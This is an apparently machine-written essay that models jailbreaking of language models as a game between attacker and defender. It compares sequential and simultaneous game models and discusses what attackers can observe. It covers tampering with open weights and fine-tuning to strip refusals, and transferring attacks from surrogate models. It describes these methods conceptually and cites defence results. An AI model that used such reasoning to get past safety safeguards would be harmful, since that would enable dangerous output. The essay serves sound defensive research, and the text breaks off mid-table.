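# What a jailbreak attacker can observe of a language model's defences, and which game model follows

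## What it means for an attacker to observe a defence

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. A safeguard is any part of a deployment meant to stop harmful output, and a company that offers a model to the public usually has several. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and puts standing instructions (the system prompt) before each conversation. It may also run classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block harmful inputs or outputs, and close the accounts of people who repeatedly attempt jailbreaks. Attackers still find ways past these safeguards, the company fixes the weaknesses it learns about, and the attackers try something else.

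Game theory suits the contest between attacker and defender because each side's best move depends on what the other does. Two models can describe this contest. In the sequential game, or Stackelberg game, the defender fixes its defence first, and the attacker observes it and picks the attack that works best against it. In the simultaneous game, or Nash game, each side chooses without observing the other's choice. The same defence can look much stronger under one model than under the other. For example, a secret filter with one glaring hole may work tolerably well against an attacker who has to guess where the hole is, but fail completely against one who can see it. Anyone who models a deployment therefore has to ask what its attackers can observe, and "observing the defence" can mean several things.

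### Strategies, mixtures and commitments

In game theory, a game is any situation in which someone can do best only by anticipating how others will act. The players are the people or organisations involved, and a payoff is a number for how much a player values a given result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article defines a strategy as a program that specifies which action a player is to take at every point where she might have to choose. A language model's defender has to choose whenever an input arrives, so its strategy is the full rule for answering every possible input, including inputs that nobody has yet typed.

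That rule usually involves chance. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and defines the defender's strategy as π(reply | prompt), the probability of each reply given the prompt. Language models commonly sample their words, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If a model refuses a certain prompt 99 times in 100, that rate is part of its strategy, and the reply a user gets is a single sample from that strategy.

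A pure strategy involves no chance. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) uses the standard definition of a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Mixed strategies have had their most practical use in security games, which model how a force with too few guards should protect many targets. In these games, a pure strategy is one assignment of guards to targets, and a mixed strategy picks an assignment at random, with a set probability for each. Police at Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have both used schedules computed from such models.

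A best response is the action that does best for a player given what the other player does. A commitment is a strategy that the defender fixes before the attack and does not change in response to it. Some game theorists also require that the attacker can observe the strategy. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, writes that a defender cannot commit when the attacker is unable to see its strategy. For language models, it helps to separate fixing a defence from the attacker observing it. A company that installs a classifier and leaves it unchanged has fixed its defence, whether or not anyone outside the company knows about it.

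### Two trees with the same moves

Suppose a defender has two safeguards, A and B, but only enough computing power to run one. The attacker has two attacks, 1 and 2, but only enough time to try one. Safeguard A stops only attack 1, and safeguard B stops only attack 2. The defender switches on one safeguard, and then the attacker makes his attempt.

A game tree lays this out from left to right, with a node wherever a player chooses. Here is the tree for an attacker who can see which safeguard is running:

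```
defender --+-- runs A --- attacker (x) --+-- attack 1: stopped
           |                             +-- attack 2: succeeds
           |
           +-- runs B --- attacker (y) --+-- attack 1: succeeds


+-- attack 2: stopped
```

And here is the tree for an attacker who cannot:

```
defender --+-- runs A --- attacker (x) --+-- attack 1: stopped
           |                   :         +-- attack 2: succeeds
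           |                   :  one information set
           +-- runs B --- attacker (y) --+-- attack 1: succeeds


+-- attack 2: stopped
```

The two trees have the same players, moves, order of moves and results. They differ only in the dotted line, which joins x and y into one information set, a group of nodes that a player cannot tell apart when he has to act. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates the idea with a three-card poker game. A player who holds the queen does not know whether his opponent has the jack or the king, so both deals lie in one information set, and he has to bet the same way in both. If the dealer told him the opponent's card, the set would split in two and he could bet differently in each. In the first tree, the jailbreaker can likewise choose "attack 2 at x, attack 1 at y", which always works, but in the second he must pick one attack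 for both nodes.

The first tree is a sequential game and the second is a simultaneous game, even though the defender moves first in both. The difference depends on what the players know of each other's moves when they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. One may settle its plan months before the other, but if neither knows the other's plan when it decides, the game is simultaneous.

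The sequential game does not always fit an attack on a language model. The attacker always acts after somebody has deployed the model, but he may not know what defences it has.

Papers on jailbreaking treat the same exchange of prompt and reply as different games. Wen and colleagues call it a sequential game in which the attacker moves first, because the prompt precedes the reply. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), the defender leads by committing to a reply, which the attacker reads before writing his next prompt. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) instead looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Each choice may suit its paper's purpose, but none establishes whether a real attacker, typing his first prompt,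 knows the rule by which the language model will answer it.

### Strategy, draw and outcome

An attacker might observe the defender's strategy, the draw (the particular result of the defender's randomness on one occasion), or only the outcome (whether his own attempt worked). If the defender tosses a fair coin each morning to decide whether to run safeguard A or B, the strategy is "A or B, with probability 1/2 each", and the draw might be "A, today".

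In the classic sequential game, the attacker knows the defender's strategy, which is the probability of each possible assignment of guards, but not which assignment the defender will draw. Xu explains why this suits airports. Someone who watches the patrols for long enough learns how often they visit each terminal, but he has to plan his attack before the defender draws that day's assignment.

In this game's tree, the defender first chooses a probability, and chance then picks the safeguard. Farina's notes treat chance as a fictitious player that acts with fixed, known probabilities. The attacker knows which probability the defender chose but not which safeguard chance picked, so each of the attacker's information sets corresponds to one probability and contains both safeguards. Neither of the two trees above quite represents this game. In the first, the attacker sees the safeguard itself.

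Confusing a defender's mixed strategy with the draw from it leads to mistakes. Both *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) warn that committing to a mixed strategy differs from randomising over which pure strategy to commit to. The defender randomises either way, but if it makes the draw first and then commits to the result where the attacker can see, the attacker knows which safeguard he faces and the randomisation doesn't help the defender.

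An attacker may see only part of a defender's strategy. For example, he may know the model but nothing about the classifier in front of it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) handles such cases by grouping the defender's actions that differ only in the component outsiders can't see. The attacker can tell the groups apart, but not the actions within a group.

Nearly every jailbreaker sees the outcome, since he can read the model's reply. But a fluent answer to a dangerous question may be wrong, and he may be unable to tell. In the *Dynamic Stackelberg* framework, the attacker observes one reply per round, which gives him one draw from the defender's strategy and its outcome. Despite the framework's name, this is much less than the follower sees in a standard Stackelberg game, where he observes the leader's whole strategy.

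An attacker can still learn something about the defence from an outcome. In the two-safeguard case, if attack 1 fails, then A was running. If A is still running at the next attempt, attack 2 is certain to work. But if the defender tosses its coin again before every attempt, the safeguard that ran last time does not affect which one runs next. An attacker can also learn about the strategy itself from many outcomes. For example, if attack 1 fails on about 70 of 100 separate days, the attacker can infer that the defender runs A about 70% of the time.

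### What each kind of observation is worth

The example is small enough to solve completely. Give the attacker 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let the defender lose whatever the attacker gains. The game is then zero-sum: one player can do better only if the other does worse. The attacker's payoffs are these:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 0 | 1 |
| Safeguard B | 1 | 0 |

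An attacker who sees which safeguard is running picks the attack that it lets through. He succeeds with probability 1.

If the attacker sees only the mix, he knows that the defender runs A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, but not which one is running. Attack 1 works when B is running, so it succeeds with probability 1 − p, and attack 2 succeeds with probability p. The attacker does best by choosing the likelier attack, which succeeds with the larger of these two probabilities. The defender minimizes that probability by setting p to 1/2. Both attacks then succeed half the time, so knowing the mix gives the attacker no reason to prefer either one.

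If the attacker sees nothing, he can choose between the two attacks with equal probability. He then picks the right one with probability 1/2, whatever the defender does, and he cannot do better against a defender who also randomises evenly. The only Nash equilibrium is for both sides to randomise evenly. If either side favoured one option, the other would always play the reply that exploits this, and the first side would then want to change.

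The attacker's success rate is 1 when he sees the draw, and 1/2 when he sees only an even mix or nothing at all. The last two rates are equal because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, a player who may randomise can guarantee himself the same expected payoff whether he announces his mixed strategy first or hears the other player's first.

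The order of moves doesn't matter in this game only if both sides can randomise. Without randomising, whoever must move first is certain to lose, because the other side can choose the attack or safeguard that beats theirs. If both sides can randomise, the attacker's expected payoff is 1/2 in either order. In the simultaneous game, he does at least as well as when he reveals his mixed strategy first and at most as well as when he sees the defender's first, so the value of that game is also 1/2. Xu states the general result that in zero-sum games all the standard equilibrium concepts, including Stackelberg and Nash, give the same payoffs.

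Wen and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for the case in which the attacker shows his attack first. They assume that every prompt has some safe reply, such as a refusal. At their equilibrium, the defender gives a best response to each prompt separately, so every reply it might give is safe. This guarantee may not carry over to a deployed model, which sees the prompt before it answers but follows a rule that training fixed earlier. That rule may be a poor one for prompts that its trainers never thought of. Wen and colleagues say that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, and they approximate it by training the two sides in turn. A jailbreaker who uses a prompt that he knows the rule handles badly is exploiting the defender's earlier commitment to that rule, even though his prompt comes before the reply.

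### When observation changes the result

An attacker who sees the mix does no better than one who sees nothing if the defender mixes in the best proportion. At p = 0.7, an attacker who knows the mix uses attack 2 and succeeds 70% of the time, while one who tosses a coin succeeds 50% of the time. Knowing the mix therefore adds 20 percentage points, and this advantage grows as the mix becomes more lopsided. The extreme case is a deterministic defence, which runs the same safeguard every time. A classifier that blocks every input scoring above a set threshold is deterministic, since it always gives the same verdict on the same input. In the two-attack example, an attacker who knows which safeguard a deterministic defender runs succeeds with probability 1. Secrecy lowers that to 1/2 for an attacker who has no idea which safeguard is running and tosses a coin, but only until a leak, a lucky inference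 or, as above, a single failed attempt reveals it.

Choosing evenly at random among safeguards is no better than a deterministic defence if the attacker sees which safeguard is running before he chooses his attack and it stays in place until he has made his attempt. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* uses the term "pure-commitment games" for games in which the leader can commit only to a pure strategy. A defender is in effect playing such a game if the attacker can see its every random choice, however good its random numbers are.

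The minimax theorem applies only when the two sides' payoffs are exact opposites. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that this is not true of jailbreaking, because attacker and defender have distinct objectives. This seems right. A company that refuses a harmless medical question annoys a customer without benefiting any attacker, and an attacker spends time and money on attempts, which need not matter to the company. The best defence can then differ between the sequential and simultaneous games, and being observed may help the defender. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) showed in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a player who commits first to a strategy the other side sees does at least as well in equilibrium as in the simultaneous game.

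## Writing down what the defender has committed to

The first step in deciding which game fits a deployment is to list everything on the defender's side that affects how the service answers a harmful prompt. A hosted chat service usually has six such components: the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how it responds; the system prompt; the classifiers on inputs and outputs; the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of each word; the company's enforcement of its rules on users' accounts; and its policy, published or not, for updating the other five.

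| Component | Who sets it | How long it stays fixed | Can it change without notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company that trains the model | Until the company replaces them | Not behind a pinned version name; otherwise yes |
| System prompt | The company in its own app; the developer in a product built on the model | Until its writer edits it | Yes |
| Classifiers | The company that hosts the model; developers can add their own | Until their owner retrains or adjusts them | Yes |
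| Sampling settings | The company in its own app; often the caller in a developer's interface | Sometimes only for one request | Yes, and the caller may be the attacker |
| Account enforcement | The company | The rule can outlast an attack; a user's standing can change at any prompt | Yes |
| Update policy | The company | Until the company revises it | Yes, though breaking a published promise has a cost |

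Companies document the weights best. In 2025 Anthropic told developers that snapshots (saved versions of a model) with the same date are identical on every platform and do not change. It also offered aliases, short names that point to the newest snapshot. According to its *Models overview*, Anthropic typically moves an alias within a week of releasing a new snapshot. It now also ties some undated names, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, to a single snapshot, so a name without a date is not always an alias that will move.

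Other names are designed to point to newer models over time. In its *Changelog* for 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced a new snapshot behind the name chat-latest and said that it would keep updating it regularly. In May of that year, OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the developer interface without changing its name. An attacker who spends a month developing an attack on a name like this may finish after the model behind it has been replaced.

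Pinning a model's name fixes the model but not the safeguards around it. OpenAI promises to email affected customers when it retires a model, and it gave six months' notice for one image model scheduled to shut down in December 2026. An attacker can use such notices to estimate how long a model will remain available. But a company that retrains a classifier has no affected customers to warn, and it has good reason not to announce the change.

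The defender may not control the sampling settings. Anthropic explained that developers calling Claude Opus 4.1 could set either of two sampling controls, but not both at once. When the caller chooses the setting, the defender has committed only to the range of values it allows.

Two people who type the same prompt may face different defences if they have different kinds of account. In its *Changelog* for August 2026, OpenAI announced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved people doing authorised security work. A deployment with tiers like these needs a separate list of commitments for each kind of account.

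### What outlasts the search

A component counts as a commitment only if it stays the same from the attacker's first trial prompt to his last use of the attack he finds. Suppose he needs ten days to find a way past an input classifier, and the company retrains that classifier every week. By the time he finds an attack, the classifier he started with has been replaced. For an attacker who needs only an afternoon, the same classifier is effectively a commitment. Whether a component counts therefore depends on how often the company updates it and how long the attacker's search takes. Because the second depends on his query budget, the inventory has to specify which attacker it is for.

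If a classifier update closes the hole the attacker was using, it wastes his search. If the hole stays open, he loses nothing, and for his purposes the old commitment still stands. This is true whether the company made the update in response to him or on a routine schedule.

Some components change constantly under a fixed rule. Suppose a company closes any account after its third flagged prompt. The rule belongs in the inventory as the commitment, even though the attacker's standing changes as he works. If staff instead decide each case as they see fit, there may be no stable rule to write down. Their decisions are then moves the defender makes during the game.

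### Where a round begins

The published models' disagreement over who moves first comes largely from what each one calls a move. A conversation alternates between prompts and replies, so either side can "lead", depending on where a round begins:

```
prompt 1 --> reply 1 --> prompt 2 --> reply 2

|- attacker leads -|
             |- defender leads -|
```

In both rounds the defender's move is a single reply. The defender also makes a much larger move when it chooses its policy, meaning its whole strategy. Neither bracket includes this choice, because a company makes most of it when it trains and configures the model, before the first prompt arrives.

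In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Zhengye Han and Quanyan Zhu start each round with the defending model's reply. The model can accept, reject or redirect each prompt. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and any other ending gives both 0. Their introduction describes the defender, as leader, committing to a safety policy, but in the formal game it commits to one reply per round.

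The paper's solution concept is a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium. At every point in the conversation, the defender picks the reply that leaves it best off once the attacker has made his best follow-up. The players find these choices by working backwards from the end of the conversation. This assumes perfect information, meaning both sides know every earlier move and can follow the tree of possible continuations. A real attacker can read the conversation so far, but he doesn't know how the model would answer prompts he hasn't sent.

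The defender faces no penalty for blocking a harmless question, so a model that refuses everything gets a payoff of 0, the highest possible, and nothing in the equilibrium favours a useful model over it.

Since nobody can compute this equilibrium over all possible prompts, Han and Zhu replace it with a local condition. Let v be 1 if the current prompt produces a jailbreak and 0 if not, and let v̄ be the average success of similar prompts. When v is not 1, the condition is v̄ ≤ v + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. So if the current prompt fails, similar prompts should rarely succeed. The condition doesn't rule out a successful prompt elsewhere, or even a rare one nearby.

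Their defence tries to meet this condition with a blocklist that grows during the attack. The defence stores prompts that have produced jailbreaks, simulates likely follow-ups to find more, and rejects new prompts that are too similar to any stored one. The list may change after any query, but the rule for extending it and the similarity threshold stay fixed. The inventory should therefore record the rule as the commitment and the current list as something that changes under it.

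In tests on the model DeepSeek-V3, an automated attacker saw only replies and used the successful ones to guide its search. Over 50 rounds, it averaged 17.0 jailbreaks without the defence and 5.0 with it. Over 200 rounds, the averages were 79.0 and 39.4, so the share of jailbreaks that the defence prevented fell from about 71% to 50%. Against a simpler search without this guidance, the share stayed between 76% and 79%. These are averages of five runs that varied a good deal, but they suggest that an attacker who makes better use of what he sees can make this defence less effective over time.

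Wen and colleagues start the round one step earlier, at the prompt, which the attacking model produces by rewriting a request. The defender earns reward for harmless output, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the negative of that reward, plus a small term for keeping to a set format, so the game is zero-sum apart from formatting.

The safety guarantee holds at a subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, which requires the defender to have a best reply even to prompts that the attacker never sends. The attacker picks the prompt that does best given all those replies, so he must know, or correctly predict, the defender's whole policy. In training, the attacking model approximates this knowledge by trying many prompts on a frozen defender. A person attacking a deployed service would have to acquire it by sending queries.

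Training helped but did not reach the equilibrium. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of a fixed set of adversarial prompts fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. The success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that adapts to its target, fell only from 75.0% to 54.7%. At the equilibrium both rates would be zero, apart from disagreements between judges over what counts as harmful. The deployed defender is therefore a fixed and imperfect policy, and an attacker gains by learning where it fails.

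### Equilibria between whole policies

The other two models use a Nash equilibrium as the solution. Prompts still come before replies in these games, but the equilibrium condition applies to each side's whole policy.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu and colleagues have a single language model play both attacker and defender. It rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. A reward model scores the exchange at −1 if the reply is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The defender is trained to maximise this score and the attacker to minimise it, which makes the game zero-sum.

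Their main theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. It assumes that a plain refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt, an attacker could hold the defender's score to −1 by always sending that prompt, so the equilibrium attacker must hold it to −1 or lower. But the defender could then raise its score to 0 by refusing every prompt, and no such improvement is possible at an equilibrium.

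The argument works if each prompt has one fixed answer. It proves less about a model that samples its answers, because a prompt can have a positive average score even if the model sometimes answers it unsafely. Suppose the attacker's equilibrium prompts average 0.2, and the defender answers some other prompt unsafely 10% of the time, scoring −1, and safely the rest of the time, scoring 0.8. That prompt averages 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62. The attacker wants low scores, so he has no reason to switch to it, and the defender has no reason to fix its answer to a prompt the attacker never sends, so the unsafe reply can remain in the equilibrium. Wen and colleagues make the general criticism that a Nash equilibrium guarantees safety only in expectation, which is why they require a best reply to every prompt.

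A real attacker may have different payoffs from the ones in this example. If he can send a prompt repeatedly and needs only one harmful answer, he wants the prompt that averages 0.62.

Liu and colleagues note that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach it. If training had reached it, then by the minimax theorem an attacker who saw the defender's whole policy could not have pushed the average score below the equilibrium value. In their tests on Qwen2.5-14B, training cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that refines single prompts, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of an attack spread over several turns of conversation fell only from 76% to 66%. Seeing the policy would probably still help an attacker find the remaining failures.

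In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum assumption. If the attacker's payoff were the negative of the defender's, the attacker would win whenever the defender produced gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Training could then reward attacks that merely make the model incoherent.

AdvGame is a game between two separate models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning, and the defender replies. If the request is harmless, the defender's goal is to comply and the attacker's is to make it deflect, which means steering the user towards safe, related information. If the request is harmful, the defender's goal is to deflect and the attacker's is to make it comply. A judge compares pairs of attempts against these goals. Both models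 are also penalised for drifting far from their original versions.

Paulus and colleagues show that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and that the defender's best policy at that equilibrium does not depend on what the attacker does. The result assumes that the defender can change its reply to one prompt without changing its replies to others, which no real network can do. The policy in their derivation also depends on the original request and on whether it was harmful, but the model they train receives only the rewritten prompt and has to infer both.

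That difference matters for the choice of game. Take a question about drug doses that both nurses and poisoners might ask in the same words. The defender does best to deflect if poisoners send most copies and to answer if nurses do. When the defender can't see who is asking, its best reply depends on how often attackers use that wording, which is part of the attacker's strategy. The two sides' choices then depend on each other again, so it may well matter who commits first and who observes whom.

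### From training to deployment

Treating a single reply as a commitment is a common mistake. In Han and Zhu's experiments, the simulated attacker drops a prompt as soon as the model rejects it. This makes sense if the model always answers that prompt the same way. But if the model refuses it nine times in ten, the refusal was one random draw, and an attacker who knew the policy would send the prompt again. A test that stops after one refusal can therefore make a randomised defence look stronger than it is. A successful jailbreak isn't a commitment either, since the same prompt may fail the next time.

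The training schedule doesn't affect what someone outside the company can see of the deployed model, so it is also a mistake to infer the order of information in deployment from the order of training. Wen and colleagues freeze one model while they train the other. Liu and colleagues update both roles in one shared network, and Paulus and colleagues train two networks at the same time. These choices do affect how good the defender becomes. When Paulus and colleagues stopped training the attacker to find jailbreaks, the resulting defender let through 16.6% of one set of adversarial prompts, compared with 8.5% for a defender whose attacker kept improving.

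An attacker can also see more at deployment than during training. In training, Liu and colleagues let each role reason privately before it acts, so the attacker sees only the defender's final answer. Anyone who downloads the trained weights can run the model and also read the defender's reasoning.

Both models in AdvGame adapted throughout training, but for the tests Paulus and colleagues changed the game by fixing the defender and letting new attacks adapt to it. Against their Qwen defender, PAIR, which needs only the model's replies, succeeded 7.2% of the time. GCG, which needs access to the model's internals, succeeded 25.3% of the time. Access does not explain the whole gap, because GCG also produces unreadable text of a kind that Paulus and colleagues deliberately left out of training. Still, an attacker can run GCG directly on the model if the company publishes the weights, but has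 to work from the replies if the company offers it only through a chat window.

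## Open weights and fine-tuning services

Some companies publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run the model on their own computers. Others keep the weights private but sell fine-tuning, which is further training on data the customer supplies. In both cases an attacker can change the defence as well as study it. Neither the sequential nor the simultaneous game, as described so far, allows for this.

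### Holding the strategy itself

An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights has its whole strategy, because he can compute the probability of any reply to any prompt without contacting the company that made the model. He pays for computing time but not per query, and nobody bans him for suspicious prompts because nobody else sees them. He also controls the sampling, so randomness in the model's replies protects very little. If the model answers a certain harmful prompt once in a hundred tries, he can run it until it does.

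The attacker still has to search for a prompt that works, because nobody can check every prompt. But he can see whether a change to the prompt made refusal slightly less likely, while a user of a chat service may see only one refusal after another.

Some papers assume this attacker can do even more. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a white-box attacker can change any part of the model and access its training data. An attacker who has the weights doesn't necessarily have the training data, since a company can publish the weights without it.

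Publishing weights is also the most durable commitment a defender can make. The company can release a safer version later, but people who have the old one can keep using it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once its weights are public. An attacker can therefore spend a year getting past the model's safety training, and their copy will not change in that time.

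### New actions as well as new information

So far this fits the sequential game, but someone with the weights can also edit them. Write π for the published model, x for a prompt, and u(π, x) for the probability that x gets harmful output from π. If a success is worth 1 to the attacker, then in the sequential game he obtains

max over x of u(π, x).

If he can first make a change m to the weights, at a cost c(m), he obtains

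max over m and x of [u(π_m, x) − c(m)],

where π_m is the edited model. One of his options is to change nothing, which costs nothing, so he never does worse than in the sequential game. He may do much better.

The earlier example with two safeguards shows that an extra action can help an attacker even when more information can't. Suppose the defender can now run A and B together. Both attacks fail, so even an attacker who knows everything about the defence succeeds with probability 0. If he can switch the safeguards off, he succeeds with probability 1, even if he has no idea how they work.

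*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on free-response questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After further training that rewarded it for complying and made it better at biology, it beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Someone who had tested only the released model would have concluded that it gave no help with these questions.

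### What retraining can achieve

Wallace and colleagues did this retraining at OpenAI to estimate the worst an attacker could do with the model. The company would not be able to recall the weights once it published them, so it had to work out the attacker's best response before releasing them, as the leader in a sequential game does. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training software, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

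The retraining brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. Its biology scores also rose, partly because it had stopped refusing. But it beat OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model at the time, on only one of the company's four biology tests, by one point. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model.

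The retraining achieved little in cybersecurity. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and no version could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Removing a model's refusals lets an attacker use the skills it already has, but adding new skills is harder.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. A well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching published code for weaknesses on his own machines. Having the weights also hides his use of the model, but so many attempts on someone else's live system would probably be detected.

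According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this retraining left the larger model below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The conclusion depends on how well OpenAI simulated an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get further. But they did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

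Other open models have been no better at keeping their refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, or 360 attempts per model. An outsider could have made all of these attempts without the model's developer knowing. The paper counted only attempts that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. It rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

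A company that can't stop people from editing its model may still be able to make the useful edits harder, which means raising c(m). O'Brien and colleagues tried to do this by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data from which they had removed documents that might bear on biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

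They then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject, as an attacker would. The filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred steps. The fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the need for computing power would not delay an attacker for long. O'Brien and colleagues think that the difficulty of obtaining good training data might. The text they used was a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, and it came from a collection that had cost over $200,000 to make.

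But an attacker can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it. Adding circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. No defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This may matter less than it seems, because someone who already has the right documents may not need the model's help.

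These findings are compatible with those of *TamperBench*, because Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether they contain dangerous knowledge. It seems much easier to remove a refusal than to add knowledge the model never had. Merely reducing the amount of dangerous material in the training data may not be enough, however. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that its biology scores were about what they would have expected without the cut. O'Brien and colleagues tested only small models, mostly with multiple-choice questions, so it is also unclear whether filtering would work as well on larger ones.

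### The same weights behind a private service

Companies also run open models on their own servers, with a private system prompt or classifier. An attacker who knows which model a company uses can study his own copy, but he can't edit the company's. He doesn't know the system prompt, which inputs the classifier blocks, or whether the company has fine-tuned the model. In the terms of Conitzer's partial commitment, all services built on those weights form one group, and the attacker can't tell them apart.

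Knowing a model's weights can still help an attacker get past a separate safeguard. Cai and colleagues tested LlamaGuard 2, a classifier, on prompts that the automated attack AutoDAN had produced against Llama-3-70B. When the classifier read only the prompts, it caught 71.6% of them. The other 28.4% got past it even though the attack had not targeted it, but some of them might then have failed on the model. LlamaGuard 2 is also openly available, so an attacker who guessed that a service used it could also study it on his own computer.

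An attacker who wants only harmful text has no reason to bother with the service, because he can download the model and retrain it. The service's private safeguards matter when he wants something he can't download, such as the company's data, the tools it has connected to the model, or free use of its computers. Anyone modelling such a service should therefore first ask what the attacker would gain by breaking into it.

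### From an open model to a closed one

If the target's weights are secret, the attacker can practise on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the closed one. An attack transfers if it works on both. The attacker can do most of his searching offline and query the real target only to test his best candidates. He can use the surrogate to guess part of the defender's strategy, but the guess is useful only to the extent that the two models fail in the same ways.

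Cai and colleagues cite early results in which attacks developed on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 45% of the time on Claude 1 and GPT-4, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. All three targets are now several generations old. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that jailbreaks from open models do not transfer reliably to proprietary ones, and suggests that this is because two models can give different weight to the words of the same harmful request. An attack that draws one model's attention away from the words that reveal the intent may not do so in the other.

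This suggests that attacks should transfer best between similar models, and *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found this pattern. It compared 20 open models from three families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, in 380 source-target pairs. Transfer was never weak between models with very similar internal representations. Strong jailbreaks sometimes transferred between dissimilar models too, so a company can't rely on its model being unusual for protection.

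An attacker can't measure this similarity for a closed model, because that requires access to the model's internal representations. He may be able to infer it from the model's origins. If a company publishes one model and keeps a closely related one private, it has probably given attackers a good surrogate. The same is true if a company lightly fine-tunes a public model and offers the result as its own.

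*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed attacks using one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as a surrogate and tested whether they transferred to other models. The full set of 46 models included closed systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The paper reports that transfer between models was "nontrivial", which falls well short of reliable. One obstacle is that the search adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt inside the surrogate, which requires access to its weights. The attacker then has to turn the result back into ordinary text before sending it to someone else's model. An open surrogate also reveals nothing about a closed service's classifiers.

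Defenders can exploit transfer as well. Cai and colleagues propose having a very small model draft 20 answers to each prompt and a classifier check the drafts before the main model sees the prompt. A jailbreak written for the main model often produces at least one unsafe draft, while ordinary prompts almost never do. This design cut the failure rate by an average of 32.4% compared with running the same classifier on the prompt alone, though the cut was 57% for GCG and less than 8% for AutoDAN. Cai and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to fool both models at once, partly because the two models split text into tokens differently. An attacker who knew which small model the service used would have a better chance, because he could download it and practise on it too.

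### The order of moves in a fine-tuning service

The customer of a fine-tuning service can change the model only through the data he submits. According to *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), he can't alter the model's architecture, the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) or the procedure that reduces it. An attacker who uses the service chooses a dataset d and receives access to the model T(d), where T is the provider's training procedure. Someone with the weights could run the same training himself and change the model in other ways too, so he can produce at least as many models as the customer can.

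The moves come in this order:

| Step | Who moves | What that player knows |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the base model to refuse harmful requests; fixes a screening rule | Provider | Nothing about this customer's data |
| Submits a dataset | Attacker | The published policies and any earlier verdicts, but not the exact rule |
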